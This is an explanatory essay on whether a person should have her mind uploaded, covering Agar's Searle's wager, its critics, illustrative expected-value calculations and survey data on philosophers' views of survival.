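Agar (2011), in *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, argues that she should refuse even if she thinks uploading would probably work. He calls this Searle's wager, after Blaise Pascal's wager and Searle's doubt that computers can be conscious. Pascal advised doubters to try to believe in God, because they would gain an eternity in paradise if God existed and lose very little if he didn't.

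Agar assumes that the scan destroys the brain, which leaves four possible outcomes:

| | Computers can be conscious | Computers can't be conscious |
|---|---|---|
| She refuses | She lives, with any improvements that leave her brain intact | She lives, with the same improvements |
| She uploads | She lives, free of disease and with a far greater intellect | She dies, and a machine that feels nothing replaces her |

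Agar thinks someone deciding whether to upload has a lot to lose, because he expects her to be healthy. The gerontologist Aubrey de Grey predicts that medicine will reach "longevity escape velocity", when new treatments add more than a year to people's remaining life expectancy each year. People with access to the treatments could then expect to live for a thousand years. Agar doesn't claim this prediction is right, but he expects such medicine to arrive before uploading, partly because he thinks uploading requires a complete understanding of the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom would dispute that reason, since their method is supposed to copy a brain without anyone understanding how it thinks.

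He also thinks she has little to gain. With a healthy, moderately enhanced brain she could learn languages easily and play better bridge, and few of her present desires would need anything more. He compares a one-in-ten chance of $1 million with a one-in-a-thousand chance of $100 million. Both are worth $100,000 on average, but most people would prefer the one-in-ten chance, because $1 million buys most of what they want. The argument is less convincing for someone who longs to be the machines' peer, since only a very large enhancement would satisfy her.

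### Levy's criticism and Agar's answer

Agar wrote in *Humanity's End* that the wager requires only a nonzero chance that Searle is right. The philosopher Neil Levy objects in *Searle's Wager* (2011) that nobody could live by a rule against doing anything that might be fatal, because too many actions would break it. Danaher, writing for IEET, gives the example of crossing the road. The rule would even forbid the brain implants that Agar recommends, because replacing one part of a brain might end consciousness altogether. Levy also thinks uploading is less likely to be fatal than Agar supposes, though according to IEET he takes no position on whether uploading would be rational.

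Levy is right that the size of the risk matters when deciding whether to upload. Pascal could ignore how unlikely God's existence was because an infinite reward outweighs any finite loss, but uploading offers no infinite reward. Agar makes the same point in his own article and accepts it again in his reply to Levy, *On the irrationality of mind-uploading* (2012).

Agar thinks the risk is still too high, according to Danaher's *Is mind-uploading existentially risky?* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2014). Agar appeals to epistemic modesty, the principle that if people with the same evidence as you and no ulterior motive disagree with you, you should take seriously the possibility that they are right. Someone who is 80 per cent sure that computers can think might defend that view vigorously in a seminar, but she still gives a 20 per cent chance to the view that uploading would kill her. Agar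 thinks that 20 per cent, or even less, is enough to make uploading irrational.

To show what modesty involves, Agar imagines an all-knowing being who will pay you a small sum if your philosophical views are true and kill you if they are false. Agar is fairly sure that everything is physical, but he wouldn't bet his life on it. Danaher objects that this only restates the wager. The small prize also makes the bet easy to refuse. If the prize were several centuries of life, someone with a month to live might well accept.

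Modesty about one's own view of identity can also favour uploading. A woman who feels sure that an upload would be someone else has to admit that Parfit's followers might be right, and even a small chance of a very long life could be worth more than the years she would give up.

### Putting numbers into the wager

Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we Upload Our Minds?* (2011) sets out the wager as a comparison of expected payoffs and notes that there are no figures to put into it. The figures below are invented to show how the comparison works.

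Suppose a woman has 40 years left, and an upload of her would run for 1,000 years. Let *p* be the chance that the upload would be conscious and would be her. If she values every year equally and counts death as zero, uploading is worth 1,000*p* years to her and refusing is worth 40. Uploading is then the better bet if *p* exceeds 40/1,000, or 4 per cent. In general, *p* must exceed the years she gives up divided by the years she might gain.

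If biological medicine could give her 900 years, the chance would have to exceed 90 per cent for uploading to be the better choice. At 80 per cent confidence, the two choices are equally good if she would live another 800 years without uploading, so by this reckoning a 20 per cent doubt is enough to reject uploading only for people who can expect to live longer than that anyway.

| Her situation | What refusing is worth | Chance needed for uploading |
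|---|---|---|
| Six months to live | 0.5 years | 0.05 per cent |
| Ordinary life expectancy | 40 years | 4 per cent |
| Half a chance of 900 years, otherwise 40 | 470 years | 47 per cent |
| Certain of 900 years | 900 years | 90 per cent |
| Certain of 900 years, but uploaded years are twice as good | 900 years | 45 per cent |

The third row bears on a problem Danaher finds in Agar's argument, which relies on long-life medicine being likely to arrive before uploading. If the woman doesn't have that medicine once the clinic is open, she has to bet that it will arrive before she dies, and that bet is worth less than the medicine itself.

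Each additional year might also matter less as a life gets longer. If the value of a life grew with the square root of its length, 1,000 years would be only five times as good as 40, and the chance of success needed to justify uploading would rise from 4 to 20 per cent. Philosophers disagree about the value of a very long life. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) reports that 45 per cent of those who answered the question would choose immortality and 41 per cent would not.

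The simple comparison also assumes that she must upload now or never. If she could wait until the end of her biological life, she would have her 40 years first and then the same chance of another 1,000. Waiting is better at any value of *p*, unless she might die suddenly or lose her memory to dementia before the clinic could scan her. If *p* is 50 per cent, the upload is worth an expected 500 years, so waiting is still better unless the risk of missing the scan is more than about 8 per cent. But someone who hopes to help direct a superintelligent system may not be able to wait, because others could settle its aims in much less than 40 years.

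### Dying patients, spare copies and slow replacement

Agar accepts that uploading could be rational for someone who is terminally ill. For a woman with six months to live, a one-in-2,000 chance that the upload would be her is enough to make it rational. If technicians scan her brain after she dies, she gives up no life, and the main drawbacks are the expense and whatever might happen to the upload.

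Chalmers points out that the choice already matters, because people who arrange to have their brains preserved can leave instructions about what happens next. A woman who thinks she would survive only if doctors revived her own brain should forbid a destructive scan. If she thinks she would also survive uploading, she could tell them to use whichever method works first.

A nondestructive scan wouldn't shorten her biological life either, whatever the truth about the upload. Agar still opposes it because he expects no stable agreement between people whose powers stay roughly the same and uploads whose powers keep increasing, and he fears that the uploads would take advantage of everyone else. That could be a good reason for a government to restrict uploading, but it gives one customer much less reason to refuse, since a single extra upload would hardly change the balance of power unless someone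 made a great many copies of it.

Gradual replacement, which Chalmers considers the safest kind of uploading, may improve her chances. Suppose she gives the scanner a 50 per cent chance of preserving her and gradual replacement an 80 per cent chance. If she could otherwise expect between 500 and 800 more years, she should refuse the scanner but accept gradual replacement. With only 40 years left she should accept either, and with 900 she should refuse both.

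But replacing the brain gradually mainly helps with doubts about identity. Agar's wager is about consciousness, and he applies it to gradual replacement too. He counts a person as uploaded once her mind runs mainly on electronic circuits. If Searle is right, each replacement removes a little of her ability to think. Agar compares this to Alzheimer's disease, but people with Alzheimer's tend to notice their decline when they fail at something they used to do easily. She would have no such failures, so she might not know when to stop. He therefore suggests replacing only peripheral parts of the brain, such as those that process vision, and leaving alone the parts responsible for conscious thought.

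### Losses the simple sum leaves out

The worst outcome considered so far has been death, valued at zero, but an upload's life could be worse than death. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* mentions the fear of having one's mind run on a system controlled by someone with different interests, and notes that people who think the emulation would be them might have more reason to worry.

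Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a captor would run the woman's upload for 1,000 years in conditions as bad as an ordinary life is good. The average value of the upload's life falls from 1,000 years to 900 − 100, or 800, and the minimum chance *p* that the upload would be her, for uploading to be worthwhile, rises only from 4 to 5 per cent. But if the captor ran ten copies, and she cared about each as much as she cares about herself, the average would be 900 − 1,000, or −100. Uploading would then be a bad bet at any value of *p*, and it would be worse the surer she was that the copies would be her.

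A customer would be much safer if her upload could always end its own life, because nobody could force it to live through a thousand bad years. However, whoever owned the computer might disable that option or restart the upload from a saved copy. She should therefore find out who will keep her scan and what the law lets them do with it. This applies just as much to nondestructive scanning and to scanning after death, where she otherwise seems to have almost nothing to lose.

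### All five questions at once

Someone who wants to share in the growth of machine intelligence by uploading needs five conditions to hold. The emulation must be faithful, it must be conscious, it must be her (or have whatever relation to her matters), she must survive its growth, and she must have a real part in the larger system. If each condition independently has an 80 per cent chance of holding, the chance that all five hold is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. Someone who wanted only a long life as an upload, without much growth, would need just the first three, which have a combined chance of about 51 per cent.

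As Danaher notes in Philosophical Disquisitions, you can make almost anything seem improbable by joining enough uncertain claims together. The alternative, living for 900 years in a biological body, also requires researchers to develop the treatments, the treatments to work for her, and her to be able to afford them and avoid fatal accidents for that long.

The five questions aren't independent. If the upload feels nothing, it can hardly be her, and she can't take part in anything through it. If Chalmers is right about functional organization, a more faithful emulation is more likely to be conscious. Anyone who thinks psychological continuity is enough for survival has a reason to answer yes to both the third and fourth questions. Philosophers' opinions show some of these links. SelfAwarePatterns' *What philosophers believe 2020 edition* (2021), a blog post about a survey of philosophers,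 notes that those who think people survive teletransportation also tend to think people survive uploading. The post reports weaker correlations between these views and the view that future AI systems could be conscious.

If all five answers always held or failed together, the combined chance would be 80 per cent. If exactly one of them always failed, the combined chance would be zero, even though each would still have an 80 per cent chance of holding. Some of the answers do become less likely as others become more likely. For example, changing more to keep up with the machines makes an upload more likely to have some influence but less likely to be the same person.

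A person considering uploading would do better to estimate each chance assuming the earlier answers were yes. For example, a woman might give 80 per cent to a faithful emulation, 90 per cent to its being conscious if it is faithful, and 70 per cent to its being her if it is conscious. That gives her about a 50 per cent chance of waking up as an upload. If she then gives 80 per cent to surviving its growth and only 25 per cent to having a real say, because she expects uploads to arrive late, her chance of getting everything she wanted is about 10 per cent. She may still have good reason to upload, since she could enjoy a long life without any say. But paying for the scan mainly to help direct a superintelligence would be a mistake.

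### What informed people believe

Chalmers reports that 38 per cent of the 931 philosophers in the 2009 PhilPapers survey accepted or leaned towards the view that people survive teletransportation, while 31 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that they die. Most of those with a psychological view of identity chose survival. Those with a biological view chose death by 70 per cent to 12, and those with a further-fact view chose death by 47 per cent to 33.

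The 2020 survey included a question that PhilPeople words as "Mind uploading (brain replaced by digital emulation): survival or death?" Bourget and Chalmers report that 551 respondents (54 per cent) accepted or leaned towards death and 279 (27.5 per cent) towards survival, while 187 gave other answers. On teletransportation, 40 per cent in the same survey favoured death and 35 per cent survival. Philosophers may be more pessimistic about uploading because some of them doubt that a computer could be conscious. The question doesn't specify whether the emulation is conscious, or whether the replacement is sudden or gradual, so two people could answer "death" for different reasons. The 2020 survey also covered a broader group of philosophers than the 2009 one, so the two sets of figures don't show that philosophers have changed their minds.

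Agar suspected that a poll of philosophers of mind would show some hostility to Searle's argument. In a survey of philosophers of all kinds, 67 per cent said that the Chinese room doesn't understand Chinese, and 18 per cent said that it does. But only 27 per cent rejected the view that some future AI systems will be conscious, while 39 per cent accepted it. Many philosophers must therefore agree with Searle about the room and, like him, not rule out conscious machines.

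People who work on preserving the dead are much more hopeful. In 2025, *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* asked 22 of them about whole brain emulation "as a revival option for yourself", if "done optimally". Sixteen (73 per cent) thought it would be revival with continuity of experience, thirteen of them mostly or fully and three only leaning that way. Five (23 per cent) thought it would not, four of them mostly or fully and one only leaning that way. The remaining person was unsure. With so few respondents, one changed answer could move either percentage by more than four points. The organisers recruited people through a biostasis conference and their own contacts, and people who doubt that anyone can be revived rarely take up such work. Even so, another survey found that only about half of cryonicists thought an emulation would be them in the ways that matter.

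These percentages are the shares of philosophers who chose each answer, not the chance that uploading works. A philosopher who leans towards "death" may be 55 per cent sure or 95 per cent sure, and is counted the same either way. Experts' opinions are also most useful when events regularly correct them, as happens with weather forecasters, who find out the next day whether it rained. No philosopher has ever found out whether an upload was the original person.

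The disagreement gives a customer good reason not to be certain either way. If she puts her chance of surviving the upload somewhere between 10 and 90 per cent, she may not need a more exact figure. She should upload at some point if she has 40 years left and nothing worse than death to fear, but keep her brain if she is certain of 900 healthy years. She would need a better estimate only if her prospects fell between these cases, or if she couldn't trust the people running the computer.
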